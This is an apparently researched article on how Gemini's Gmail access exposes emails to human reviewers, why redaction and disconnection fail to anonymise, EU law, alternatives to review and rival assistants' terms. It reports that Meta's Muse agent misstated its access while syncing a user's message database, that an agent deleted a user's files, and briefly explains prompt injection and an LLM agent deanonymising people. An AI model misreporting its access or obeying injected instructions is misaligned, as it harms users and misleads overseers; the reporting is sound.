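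In September 2025, media reported that GlobalLogic had fired workers who were improving Gemini and Google's AI search features, according to SOMO, a Dutch research organisation that studies multinational companies. That April, GlobalLogic employees had published a letter demanding fairer pay and more job security. Job security also affects privacy, because when new raters replace those who leave, more people have had access to the material.

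SOMO also describes Google-related work elsewhere. A crowdwork platform that Google used made workers waive their right to collective legal action, as Intercept Brasil revealed in 2024. In the Philippines, people labelling data for Google's self-driving cars reported pay below the legal minimum. Neither case involves Gmail, but they suggest that some people who handle data for Google work outside the United States.

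### What reviewers of other assistants have seen

In August 2025, Business Insider interviewed contractors who had reviewed users' conversations with Meta's AI, a competitor to Gemini. They said they regularly saw personal details such as names, phone numbers and email addresses. One estimated that more than half of the thousands of chats they reviewed each week contained such details. Meta replied that it had strict policies on access to personal data and limited what contractors saw.

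The figure is one worker's estimate, not a measurement, and Meta's arrangements may differ from Google's. Still, people had put many of those details into the chats themselves. When Gmail is connected, Gemini also brings in text that other people wrote, often with a name and an address at the top, and the user may not know that text is there.

Google's best-documented case of human review involves audio from Google Assistant, its voice assistant at the time. In July 2019, the Belgian public broadcaster VRT reported on more than 1,000 recordings it had received from a worker at a Google subcontractor who helped transcribe them. In 153 of them, nobody appeared to have given the command that wakes the assistant. The rest were ordinary use, but the journalists heard addresses and other private details, tracked down some of the speakers and played them their own recordings.

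Google said that the recordings were not linked to user accounts and that the worker had broken its data-security rules by leaking them. Both points may be true, but they did not help the people VRT found. One person with access and a reason to share the material is enough to cause a leak. This worker wanted to alert the public, but someone else might want to sell the material or embarrass a neighbour.

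Google paused human transcription after the leak and later required users to opt in before reviewers could listen to their recordings. The effect is still visible in Gemini, where Google does not use audio from spoken conversations to improve its services unless the user turns on a separate setting. It does use the transcripts while Keep Activity is on. If Ms Brandt had asked her question aloud, the recording of her voice would have been better protected by default than the text of the clinic's email.

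### The missing figures

In 2019, Google said its language experts reviewed about 0.2 per cent of Assistant audio snippets. It has published no equivalent figure for Gemini, so the "subset" of chats that reviewers see could be one in a hundred or one in a million. We also do not know whether Google picks chats at random or prefers those with poor answers, personal data or some other feature.

The old figure can illustrate why the share of chats reviewed matters. Suppose Google reviewed one chat in 500 (0.2 per cent) at random, and a user had 100 chats a year containing email. The chance that a reviewer would read at least one of them is 1 − (499/500)¹⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent. If the share were one in 10,000, the chance would be about 1 per cent. The user is hypothetical, and nothing indicates that either share is right for Gemini.

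Even a small share can also mean a lot of reading. If ten million people each had 100 such chats a year, reviewers would see two million of them at a rate of one in 500, and 100,000 at one in 10,000. At the lower rate, most users would have little to worry about, but the contractors would still handle a large amount of private correspondence.

Google does not publish the number of reviewers, their employers or the countries they work in. It says only that they include "trained service providers", which confirms that it uses outside companies. Users cannot find out from Google's help pages whether a reviewer might live in their town or work under weaker privacy laws.

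Myers reports that Google told CyberGuy that people may see content from Gmail and Drive in "limited circumstances", a phrase Google has not defined either. It suggests that something unusual has to happen first, which is true of review after feedback or a suspected breach of the rules. But any chat saved under the default setting is eligible for review to improve the service. The only possible limits on that review are how many chats Google selects and how much email they contain, and Google has disclosed neither.

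## Whether reviewed emails can still identify people

Google safeguards chats that outside reviewers read by separating the chats from the user's account and reducing the personal information in the text. These two steps don't necessarily make a chat anonymous, and Google doesn't claim that they do.

### Disconnected, reduced and anonymous

Disconnecting a chat removes its link to the Google Account it came from but leaves the text unchanged, so a greeting such as "Dear Ms Brandt" remains in the email. In *Der Nachtrag in Klammern*, a German blogger objects that disconnection helps little if the email itself contains a name, an address and a customer number.

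Software that reduces personal information typically looks for details such as names and phone numbers, then deletes them, covers them with a label or replaces them with invented ones. Google doesn't specify which details it looks for or how many it finds. "Reduce" is also a weak commitment, since software that deleted a phone number but left the name would meet it.

Under the European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), such steps make data anonymous only if the resulting data does not relate to a person whom someone could identify by means they are reasonably likely to use. A person can be identifiable without a name if others can tell them apart and treat them differently.

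Google uses "disconnected" and "anonymised" for different things. Its October privacy notice states that chats are "disconnected from your account before being sent to service providers". The notice uses "anonymised data" elsewhere, for data that Google can create from chats whatever the user's settings, and does not apply the term to the chats that reviewers read.

Google promises to reduce personal information on its page about Connected Apps, which still listed both steps on 10 November, according to the German blogger. Google does not guarantee either step when it is dealing with abuse or harm.

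The promise covers only what "trained service providers" review. Google makes no such promise about what its own employees review. It may take the same steps for them, but an employee could read Ms Brandt's chat with her account attached without Google breaking its promise.

Some information stays with a reviewed chat, such as the user's language, device type and location. Google stores the location as a general area of more than three square kilometres with at least 1,000 users. But the email contains the clinic's street address, so the general area does not hide Ms Brandt among those users.

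### The clinic's email, stripped in stages

Gemini retrieved the clinic's three-line email to tell Ms Brandt whether she had a free morning. Suppose Google removes identifying details from the email one by one before a reviewer reads it.

Even with the account removed, the email still includes her name in the greeting and the clinic's address. Any reviewer learns that a Ms Brandt is seeing a skin doctor in that town. A stranger might find her with a web search, and a neighbour or former colleague might recognise her without searching.

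Google then removes her name but leaves her patient number. Most reviewers couldn't identify her from the number, but the clinic's staff or anyone with a stolen copy of its records could look it up.

Even with the number removed as well, the clinic could still identify the patient from its appointment diary, because Dr Amari presumably sees only one patient at 9.40 on Tuesday 20 October. The patient's sister might recognise her from the plan to visit, and a colleague might remember that she came in late that Tuesday. Google could also find her by searching its systems for the same sentences, as long as it still has the original email or chat. Nothing suggests that Google does this, but disconnecting the chat does not make it impossible.

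If Google also removed the doctor, date, time and address, hardly anyone could recognise her, but the reviewer could no longer check the time Gemini had given. Software can keep some of the email's usefulness by replacing real details with false ones consistently, for example by changing 9.40 to 11.15 in both the email and Gemini's answer.

Dr Amari can also be identified at every stage except the last. Disconnecting Ms Brandt's account does not protect the doctor, who may never have used Gemini.

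### Identifying people from text

In 2006, the internet company AOL released about 20 million search queries from around 650,000 users. It had replaced the users' identifiers with pseudonyms, much as Google disconnects chats from accounts. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues, 2026) reports that journalists then identified one woman from the content of her searches.

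AOL's release differed from Gemini's reviews in two ways that made identification easier. Anyone could read the data, and each pseudonym tied together one person's searches. Google hasn't said whether a reviewer can see several chats from the same user. But a single email can contain a full name and address, which may never appear in a search history.

Language models have since made this kind of identification much cheaper. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues studied 338 Hacker News users who had openly linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each person's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and gave the summaries to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 people (67 per cent) and named the wrong person 25 times. It cost between $1 and $4 per profile.

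The researchers acknowledge that these users were easier to identify than most, because people who link to their real names have little reason to hide clues. The agent also worked from a summary of many posts, whereas a Gemini reviewer may see only one chat.

Another of their tests is closer to the Gemini case because it used only one conversation per person. The AI company Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, and Lermen and colleagues tried to identify the 33 who had discussed their past research. The agent gave no name for 22 of them. The researchers judged that it had identified nine of the others correctly and two wrongly, though they could not fully verify the matches.

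Scientists publish papers that a searcher can match to an interview, but Ms Brandt's appointment is unlikely to be on the web. The result is more worrying for people whose emails concern public work, such as researchers or small business owners. The larger risk for Ms Brandt may be what a reader can infer about her. Lermen and colleagues note that language models can infer personal attributes from forum posts. Even a human reader could tell from her chat that she has a sister and probably a skin complaint.

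The best evidence that stripping identifying details from data can work comes from Google Search. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Alphabet, Google's parent company, to share anonymised search data with rivals. To test a sample of this data, D'Entremont and colleagues chose 98,501 real people, many from events such as conferences, built profiles of them from public sources and looked for their searches. Google checked the suspected matches and found that the team had identified about 93 people, or 0.094 per cent of its targets. That rate was below the 0.47 per cent the researchers had set in advance as an insignificant risk. Each match took an average of three hours and cost an average of €105.

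The European Commission requires much stronger measures for this data than Google has promised for Gemini chats. Alphabet must remove any query containing a name or other entity that 50 or fewer signed-in users had searched for in the previous 13 months. A similar rule would almost certainly remove Ms Brandt's patient number. Alphabet must also reduce the time of each search to the date and split people's histories into groups of at most three related queries. But the measures are meant to protect only the people who search, and they leave people mentioned in the queries in much the same position as Dr Amari.

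Alphabet has argued that search data can identify people even after identifying details are removed. It had 10 to 15 engineers and outside experts test an earlier, weaker version of the measures on a week of Irish searches, and reported that the testers identified several people in under two hours. The Commission disputed how realistic the tests were. Alphabet also had a commercial interest in the result because it opposed the terms under which it would have to share data with competitors.

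D'Entremont and colleagues express the risk as

*R* = P(*A*) × P(*D*|*A*)

where P(*A*) is the probability of an attack and P(*D*|*A*) is the probability that it succeeds. "Attack" here includes recognising someone by accident. Contracts, training and restricted access can lower the first probability, and removing details lowers the second. If a reviewer sees Ms Brandt's full name and address, the second is close to 1, so her privacy depends on the reviewer having no wish to identify her. A contract might deter a curious stranger, but it can't stop a reviewer who already knows her from recognising the name.

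### How well software removes personal details

D'Entremont and colleagues assumed that the software used on the search data would catch enough of the names and other direct identifiers. They put the lowest defensible share, called recall, at 88 per cent and suggested 97.6 per cent, which they thought would be harder to achieve. Recent tests of similar tools have produced very different recall figures.

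*Redacting Personal Data* (2026) compared four designs on 100 documents containing 900 personal details. The three that used a language-processing model each caught all 900. The fourth used regular expressions, which match text by its form, such as the digits of a phone number. It caught 800, or 88.9 per cent, and missed the names of all 100 people listed as references. It caught the name of each document's main subject because the software already had that name.

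Google should have the same advantage with its users. It knows the name on Ms Brandt's account and can search the chat for it, but software has to infer that "Amari" is a name.

Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, was one of the designs with a perfect score. It did far worse in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026), which concerns software that hides clues to race from prosecutors deciding whether to bring charges. Presidio missed at least one name in 71.3 per cent of cases. OpenAI's Privacy Filter did so in 66.6 per cent, and GABRIEL, another OpenAI tool, in 22.8 per cent when it ran on GPT-5.4. The researchers found that their own competing tool did better than all three.

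Presidio's two results differ partly because a tool is more likely to miss something when there are more details to catch. If it catches each detail with probability *r*, and its errors are independent, the probability that it misses at least one of *n* details is 1 − *r*ⁿ. With a recall of 97 per cent, this probability is 3 per cent for one detail and 70 per cent for 40. The clinic's email has about six details (patient, doctor, date, time, address and patient number), which gives 17 per cent. These figures are only a rough guide because real errors aren't independent. A tool that misses an unusual name once may miss it every time.

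Ordinary conversations are also harder to strip of personal details than tidy documents. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) found 201 messages that still contained personal details, mostly names, in tutoring chats that the company supplying them had already redacted. On *REDACT* (2026), a test with 51 kinds of detail in 25 languages, the best system, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.636 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed details and false alarms. Newer models may do better, and Google could use them.

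Personal details are even harder to hide in scanned documents. *LeakageBench* (2026) tested how well several systems could cover 11,954 personal details on 500 page images. The best system left critical details visible on 96.8 per cent of the pages that contained any. If Google's tools perform similarly, a scanned lease from Drive or a screenshot of an email could reach a reviewer with much of its personal information still visible.

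None of these studies measured the process Google uses on Gemini chats, and Google has published no error rate for it.

#### Booking codes and account numbers

O'Shei writes that automated scrubbers "routinely miss identifiers like reservation codes and account numbers", but gives no data. The studies above report no figures for reservation codes either.

The closest comparison is how well software detects US Social Security numbers. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested four tools on 1,773 documents from a collection of scans. Of the documents containing such a number, Presidio found 97 per cent, Google DLP 93 per cent, Amazon's tool 77 per cent and Microsoft's Azure service 70 per cent. Google hasn't said whether it uses DLP on Gemini chats.

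Social Security numbers should be relatively easy to find because they always have nine digits, usually grouped the same way. Airline booking codes and account numbers are harder to find, because booking codes are typically six letters and digits, like many product codes, and account numbers vary in format from one company to another. A tool can catch more of these by flagging anything that looks similar, but then it also removes harmless numbers. In the tutoring chats, 93 per cent of the numbers flagged as phone numbers and over 99 per cent of those flagged as driving-licence numbers were false alarms. Maths lessons contain unusually many numbers, but bills also contain many, and a reviewer needs the amounts to check Gemini's answer.

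O'Shei is therefore probably right that such tools miss some codes, but "routinely" is a guess, and nothing published shows how often it happens at Google. A missed booking code is more dangerous if the software has also missed the surname, because the two together are enough to open the reservation on many airline websites.

### What differential privacy protects

Differential privacy, one of the techniques Google may apply before training on personalised chats, puts a number on the most that one person's data can influence a model. Let *D* be a set of training data and *D*′ the same set without Ms Brandt's chats. A training method *M* satisfies the standard definition if, for every such pair, in either order, and every set *S* of possible trained models,

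P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε · P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*) + δ

The number ε sets the strength of the protection. With ε at 0.1, including her chats can make any outcome at most about 1.1 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ. With ε at 8, the factor is almost 3,000, so the guarantee is much weaker. Engineers usually enforce the limit by capping each example's effect on the model and adding random noise during training.

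With a small ε, someone questioning the finished model could learn very little that depended on Ms Brandt's chats, so the model would be unlikely to output a patient number found only there. The guarantee does not cover facts that the model could learn without her chats. If hundreds of patients' emails mentioned Dr Amari's skin clinic, the model might still learn what kind of doctor Amari is. Engineers can also apply the limit to each chat instead of each person, which gives weaker protection to someone with many similar chats.

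Google doesn't publish its value of ε or say whether its differential privacy guarantee covers all of a person's data or only a single chat. It also mentions differential privacy only as an alternative to reducing personal information, so it might not use it at all. In the corresponding passage for AI Mode, Google mentions only reducing personal information.

Differential privacy doesn't stop human reviewers from seeing personal details. It adds noise during training, but reviewers read the chat itself, so the clinic's email looks the same to them whatever value of ε Google chooses. A reassurance from Woodward, the head of the Gemini app, in ETV Bharat's *Personal Intelligence* (2026) also concerns only training: "we don't train our systems to learn your license plate number". That may well be true, but a reviewer could still read the number if Google's software had failed to remove it.

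### Pseudonymised and anonymous data in EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data but not to anonymous data. Pseudonymised data has had direct identifiers removed, often by replacing names with codes, but separate information can still link it to people. It remains personal data for an organisation that holds that information.

In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered how the law applies when such an organisation passes coded data to someone else. The case, *EDPS v SRB*, arose from the rescue of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from people affected by the rescue. The SRB replaced their names with random codes that only it could link back to them, as datenschutz-notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest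 CJEU judgement* explains. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB had failed in its duty to tell these people what it did with their data.

Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) reports that the court found that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it, and that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for the recipient. But the duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data, so the SRB could not avoid it by arguing that the recipient could not identify them. The court set aside a lower court's ruling in the SRB's favour, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025).

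According to the EDPB, the finding about recipients does not extend to firms that work on another organisation's behalf, so disconnected chats do not become anonymous just by reaching such a contractor. In one of the board's examples, a retailer sends excerpts from customer records to an agency for analysis. The excerpts are personal data for the agency too, because the retailer can identify the customers. By contrast, when an independent research institute receives patient records from a hospital and decides for itself how to use them, the board judges the data from the institute's own perspective.

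Gemini's outside reviewers resemble the agency, since they grade answers for Google. If Google can identify Ms Brandt from a chat, the chat is probably personal data for the contractor too, even if the contractor cannot identify her. The board's text is not final, and it was open for public comment until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*.

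The draft lists three tests for anonymity: whether the data isolates one person's record, whether someone can link it to other data about that person, and whether it allows specific conclusions about them. Even without the account, name and patient number, the clinic's email is hard to call anonymous under any of these tests, because the appointment belongs to one patient, the clinic's diary links it to her, and the address suggests a skin complaint.

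If the chat fails a test, the board still asks whether anyone is reasonably likely to have the means to identify her. Google would have trouble getting the clinic's diary, but it may still have the original email in her Gmail account. So a European regulator could reasonably treat the chat as personal data, even after Google disconnected it from her account and removed her name.

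## Whether Google needs people to read real emails

Google's safeguards do not make retrieved emails anonymous, so a reviewer may learn private things about people they could identify. This intrusion might be justified if Google had no other way to make Gemini reliable. On its privacy pages, Google calls human review "necessary" for dealing with problems users raise in feedback, but for ordinary chats it makes the weaker claim that reviewers help improve its services.

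One could argue that people have to read some real email because assistants that read email make mistakes, automated checks miss some of them, and only someone who sees the email can tell whether the answer was right.

### The case for review

Assistants make mistakes, and Google warns that Gemini may make purchases or share data with third parties unexpectedly. With email, an assistant might give the old departure time for a rescheduled flight, confuse two people called Anna, or leave a tax deadline off a to-do list. Some mistakes destroy data. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Summer Yue, who works at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to email, and it deleted files from Yue's Mac.

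Automated checks do miss problems. Anthropic's Claude assistant has an optional mode in which an automated check decides which actions it may take in Gmail without asking the user. Anthropic says in *Use Google Workspace connectors* that this check "can miss risky actions". Wrong facts may be harder to catch than risky actions, because a wrong departure time looks just like a right one.

A case involving Muse, the AI agent that Meta launched in September 2026, shows why the source matters. *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the journalist Jason Aten asked Muse how it knew about a private text conversation. Muse replied that it had seen incoming notifications and had no access to chat histories. Aten then looked at the underlying data and found what the reply hadn't revealed, that Muse was syncing the message database and had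 reached row 187,462.

The best reason to use real mail is that it contains problems nobody thought to test for. People forward half a thread, switch languages in the middle of a sentence, or agree to "Tuesday" in reply to a message that mentions three different Tuesdays. Some of the resulting faults are rare. If a fault affects one answer in 10,000, Google would need about 30,000 chats to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one example. A service with millions of users has that many chats, and fixing the fault could save thousands of people from missing a flight.

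### The mistakes a reviewer can catch

The argument's weakest assumption is that a reviewer who sees the retrieved email can tell whether the answer was right. In ordinary review, the reviewer sees only what Gemini fetched from the mailbox. If Gemini fetched both a flight confirmation and the airline's later email changing the flight, but answered from the confirmation, the reviewer can see the mistake. But if it fetched only the confirmation, the answer matches the email, and the reviewer will probably mark it as correct.

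The missed tax deadline is similar. If Gemini never found the letter, the reviewer doesn't see it either. The model's search might look careless from the record, but the reviewer can't tell from it what a better search would have found. A reviewer also may not know which Anna the user meant.

So this kind of review is good at catching errors in how Gemini uses an email, such as giving Ms Brandt's appointment as 4.40 instead of 9.40, but poor at catching failures to find the right email. Those failures may well be more harmful, because the user gets no hint that anything is missing.

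Users can open their whole mailbox and know what they meant, so they are often better judges of an AI's answer than a stranger. Anthropic makes checking easier by having Claude cite the emails it used, with links where available. In *Google's guru of Gmail* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Blake Barnes, Gmail's product head, describes similar citations for AI overviews in Gmail search. But people tend not to check an answer that looks right. Similarly, Meta executives told Axios that people asked to approve every small action may start doing so by reflex.

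### Alternatives to reading users' mail

Google could test Gemini on synthetic inboxes, which contain only invented messages. Testers know everything in them, so unlike ordinary reviewers, they can plant a flight confirmation and a later change and see whether Gemini finds both. Google already tests Gmail's AI in a related way. Barnes told Lichtenberg that Google relies heavily on "evals", sets of test cases that its technologists build and run against a wide range of inputs.

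Synthetic inboxes would lack the unexpected emails found in real ones. A tester who has never received an email with the new departure time inside a picture won't think to invent one. Language models can write thousands of varied messages, but these may be tidier than the ones people write. Researchers also have the real emails that US regulators published after the energy company Enron collapsed, though these are more than twenty years old and come from one company's staff.

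Volunteers would bring back some of the surprises of real email. They could let testers search their whole mailbox and could explain which Anna they meant. Google has a similar programme called Workspace Experiments. Under its terms, which Google updated on 31 August 2026, people with personal accounts can opt in to try new AI features in Gmail and Docs, and they accept human review on much the same conditions as in Google's 2024 trial of Gemini in Gmail. These volunteers get early access in return, and Google could pay others.

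A thousand volunteers who each had 100 chats a year about their email would produce 100,000 chats, enough for about ten examples of a fault that affects one answer in 10,000. But people in the middle of a divorce or cancer treatment are unlikely to volunteer their inboxes, so faults that occur only with emails about such matters could go unnoticed. Volunteers also can't consent for the people who write to them, so Dr Amari would be no better off.

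Reviewing only what users choose to send would respect their wishes most directly. For work accounts, Google uses such feedback to fix bugs, spot trends and improve safety features. Users could report the wrong departure time, but probably only after they had reached the airport. They often wouldn't report the forgotten deadline because they wouldn't have noticed it. To keep the exposure small, Google would also have to stop collecting a day's worth of chats with each complaint.

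Checking an answer against its source doesn't always require a person. An automated grader, which is a second AI model, can compare the clinic's email with Gemini's answer and flag that the times differ, and it can do this for every chat. But it may miss the same errors Gemini makes, especially if Google builds both on the same model, so someone has to check the grader's work. People could do much of that using invented emails or real ones that users volunteer.

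Even if Google kept human review, a grader could greatly reduce the number of chats people read. Suppose one answer in 10,000 has a certain fault, and the grader flags 90 per cent of the faulty answers and 1 per cent of the good ones. In a million chats it would flag about 10,100, of which 90 would have the fault. Reviewers would find one example in every 112 chats they read, compared with one in 10,000 if they read at random. These rates are invented, but even a fairly crude grader could keep reviewers from reading most users' chats.

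Google could also show reviewers the prompt and the answer without the retrieved text. According to *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic had a similar policy as of December 2025. It excluded raw content from connectors (its name for links to services such as Google Drive) from training data and feedback, unless the content had been copied into the conversation. Reviewers who saw only Ms Brandt's question and Gemini's answer could judge whether the reply was clear and helpful, but they couldn't verify the time. They also wouldn't learn that she was seeing a skin doctor. This protection fails when the answer repeats the email, as it does when someone asks for a summary of a letter.

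Together, these methods would probably cover most of what reviewers do now, and synthetic inboxes would catch errors that reviewers can't. Google would miss rare faults in unusual mail that no tester invents, no volunteer has and no grader notices. That is a real loss of unknown size. Estimating it would require the number of faults that reviewers of real email find and other methods miss, which Google does not give in its explanation of human review.

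### Detecting abuse

The safety case is stronger, because an email can contain the evidence of an attack. In a prompt injection attack, for example, someone hides instructions in a message to make an assistant that reads it send private data to someone else. Investigators can't study the attack without seeing the message. People who misuse Gemini also won't volunteer their chats or send helpful feedback, and Google can learn what its filters miss only by checking some of the chats they let through.

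This justifies reading suspicious chats, plus some unflagged ones to test the filters, but not using the same access to improve restaurant recommendations. Google already partly separates the two purposes, since safety review continues when Keep Activity is off. It could still investigate abuse if it stopped having people read email to improve answers.

Google has written a narrower rule of this kind for some cloud customers. Its *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* allows Google to keep data for up to 30 days and permits human review "as necessary", solely to ensure safe and compliant use. Microsoft went further with its workplace Copilot. An older version of its documentation describes monitoring for abuse in real time without any standing access to customers' data, "either for human or for automated review". This shows that a large company was willing to work this way, but it is unclear how much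 abuse the approach misses.

### Connected email at other companies

Several of Google's competitors offer assistants that can search a person's Gmail. As of August 2026, OpenAI said that it did not train its general models on data taken directly from connected Google apps, or on anything derived from that data. It made exceptions for conversations that users submit as feedback, text they paste in or upload, and whatever appears in ChatGPT's answers. Under those terms, OpenAI would not train on the clinic's email itself, but it could train on a ChatGPT answer that mentioned the 9.40 appointment. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026), the company trains on individuals' chats unless they opt out.

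Anthropic has nearly the same rule for Claude, including the exception for answers that contain specific information from an email. Its documents are inconsistent about whether it can train on consumer data by default. Anthropic says in its connector documentation that this training "requires explicit opt-in", but the privacy policy quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, allows it "unless you opt out".

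In its description of Copilot's connections to other services, Microsoft says it does not train Copilot on data from them. According to *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta lets people opt out of having their interactions used for training, which implies that Meta otherwise trains on them, but it is unclear whether "interactions" includes the emails Muse has read.

| Assistant | Training on retrieved email | Reading by people | Default for training on chats | Date of terms |
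|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | Not on the retrieved text, but on answers containing it, pasted text and feedback | Authorised staff and contractors may read user content for abuse, support and legal reasons, and to improve models unless the user opts out | On | March, August and December 2026 |
| Anthropic's Claude | Not on the retrieved text, but on answers containing it if training is allowed | By default, only after feedback or to enforce the usage policy | Documents conflict | December 2025 and November 2026; page on staff access undated |
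| Microsoft's consumer Copilot | No | Some conversations, to improve the product and for safety, with no opt-out | On, excluding email contents | May and July 2026 |
| Meta's Muse | Unclear | Unclear | On | September 2026 |

Google is therefore unusual in training on the retrieved text itself, but less unusual in letting people read chats. Like Google, OpenAI advises users not to enter sensitive information they would not want someone to review. Microsoft offers no opt-out from human review, so its terms are stricter on users than Google's in that respect. Copilot's answers also stay in the conversation history, along with any email content they include. Anthropic describes the narrowest human access of the four, limited to feedback and enforcement of its rules.

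Google's rules may be the reason some of these competitors don't train on Gmail. OpenAI refers to "Google-specific data-use limitations", and Unless, a smaller software company, promises in its *Third party usage policies* (2026) to obey the "Limited Use" rules in Google's policy on user data. But Google's rules can't fully explain Microsoft's terms, which also cover Outlook.com, Microsoft's own email service. Microsoft, like Google, owns both the email service and the assistant, yet it says it doesn't train on the mail.

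Meta may provide the best test. It plans to let people encrypt everything Muse holds about them with a key that only they have, so Meta could not read it. In October, Business Today's *Meta Muse AI is learning more about you than you may realise* reported that this option was not yet available. If Muse remains a good assistant for people who turn on the encryption, the claim that a company must be able to read its users' email will be much harder to defend.

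### Google's terms for organisations and outside developers

The closest comparison is Google's work accounts, where the Gemini app can search an employee's mail without ordinary human review. Google evidently doesn't need to read a group's email to serve that group. But the work version may benefit from what Google learned by reviewing consumers' chats, so this doesn't prove that Google could do without such review everywhere.

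Google could also reply that organisations pay for different terms, which is a fair commercial point and common in the industry. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* likewise excludes business workspaces from training by default. But Google would then have to give up its technical argument, because a company can't sell a customer an exemption from something its product needs to work for that customer. Payment alone doesn't secure the exemption either, since reviewers can still see a subset of the data of people who pay for a Google AI plan and connect Gmail to AI Mode. Organisations have a negotiated contract and often a legal duty to protect other people's records, which individual subscribers lack.

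In November 2026, Google also set rules for other companies' AI tools. Under its Workspace AI Tools Addendum, these tools may not train models on Workspace data or store it permanently in raw form, according to Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents*. Developers must delete a user's data when someone disconnects the tool. They may keep technical material such as embeddings and memory indexes for no more than 30 days. AI agents will also have to connect through channels Google provides, and technical enforcement will begin on 1 February 2027.

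Google trains on excerpts from consumers' email but forbids outside developers to train on Workspace data. This is only partly a double standard, because Help Net Security describes the restrictions as protecting organisations' data, and Google already promises not to train its own models on that data without permission. Google and outside developers therefore follow similar rules for the same mail. The addendum does show that Google expects developers to build useful email assistants without training on the mail they retrieve. However, the reported restrictions concern training and storage, so they are weak evidence on whether anyone needs to read the mail.

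## What users agree to and what they can switch off

Under the privacy notice that Google updated in October 2026, turning off Keep Activity in the Gemini app stops ordinary human review but also disconnects the app from Gmail. Users who want the app to search their email therefore have to let Google train on the resulting chats and show some of them to reviewers, unless temporary chats offer a way around this.

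### What each setting stops

| Control | What it stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting Gmail from the Gemini app | New searches of the mailbox | Training on saved chats that contain email text, and review of them |
| Turning off Keep Activity | Training on future chats and ordinary review of them; the app's access to Gmail | Safety review; storage of new chats for 72 hours; earlier chats stay in the account |
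| Using a temporary chat | Training on that chat and ordinary review of it | Safety review; storage for 72 hours |
| Turning off Personal Intelligence for one chat | Use of connected apps, past chats and saved instructions in that chat | Saving of the chat, with training and review |
| Deleting Gemini activity | Future training on chats that no reviewer has read | Copies of reviewed chats, for up to three years; the app's access to Gmail |
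| Turning off "Smart features in other Google products" in Gmail | The app's access to Gmail | Training on saved chats that contain email text, and review of them |

Google connects Gmail, Calendar and Drive as a single item, so a user can't disconnect Gmail and keep Calendar. Disconnecting Gmail from the Gemini app leaves AI Mode's separate connection in place. Google explains on its Search help page that disconnecting Gmail from AI Mode does not delete anything from AI Mode's history.

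According to Google, turning off Personal Intelligence for a single chat doesn't stop that chat from being saved or from influencing answers in other chats. If Ms Brandt turned it off and then asked about a rash, Gemini would not use the clinic's email to personalise its answer, but a reviewer could still read what she typed. Personal Intelligence would also be back on by default in her next chat. A temporary chat would protect her question better.

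Gmail's smart features are controlled in two places in its settings. Sims explains in *Google denies Gmail reads your emails and attachments to train AI* that one group covers Gmail, Chat and Meet and includes spell check, spam filters and automatic sorting. A separate menu has two more switches for Workspace and other Google products. People who turn everything off may lose functions unrelated to Gemini. Sims also notes that some users needed several attempts to turn the features off.

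Users can keep the Gemini app out of Gmail by turning off one setting, "Smart features in other Google products", because Google says the app can't connect to Gmail unless it is on. Turning off smart features probably makes no difference to human review for someone who has never connected Gmail to the app or to Search, since Google describes such review only for connected mail.

Users can also send emails to Google without meaning to. If someone reports an abusive answer from Gemini in Gmail, Google adds the conversation to the report, including any emails that Gemini used as context. For example, a person who reports a fraudulent answer about a bank letter may also send Google the letter.

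### Why Gmail needs Keep Activity

Google states in the October notice that connected apps like Google Workspace "are unavailable if you turn off Keep activity". Turning the setting back on restores access to previously connected apps. Someone who turned it off for privacy and turned it on again months later to save a recipe could reconnect Gmail without meaning to.

On personal accounts, Google chooses to make users allow human review if they want to connect Gmail. The connection doesn't depend on such review, because when it became generally available for work accounts, Google (2025) promised that content the app gets from Workspace "is not reviewed by anyone to improve AI models". There may be a technical reason to link Gmail to saved chats, since an assistant that works on a task for several days needs a record of what it has done, but that doesn't explain why users also have to allow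 human review.

If temporary chats can search Gmail, they offer a way to avoid this, but Google does not say in the notice whether they can. They probably can't, because Google treats them in the notice like chats with Keep Activity off, and Woodward recommended them for conversations without personalisation. But a user can open a temporary chat while Keep Activity is on, which meets the stated condition for connecting Gmail. A chat without personalised answers might still search Gmail if the user directly requests it with "@Gmail".

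A user could test whether Gemini can reach Gmail from a temporary chat by asking about their email in one. If it works, they can ask about their email without allowing training or ordinary review, as long as they open a temporary chat each time. If it fails, consumers cannot connect Gmail under the October terms without allowing training and ordinary review.

In late November, Google introduced separate controls for chat history and training. These could end the problem, but only if Gmail works in the Gemini app with training turned off, and turning training off also stops ordinary human review. The October notice predates the controls and doesn't show whether either condition holds.

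### What Google keeps after a user changes their mind

Users can change the default 18-month limit on saved chats to 3 or 36 months, or keep them indefinitely. The 3-month limit gives Google less time to select a chat for review, though this won't help much if Google usually selects chats within days.

Once a reviewer has read a chat, the user can no longer delete every copy. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity, and says that the copies reviewed by service providers are no longer connected to the account. This helps to hide Ms Brandt's identity, but it also prevents her from deleting what the reviewer read. The notice describes no way for her to find out whether anyone has read her chats.

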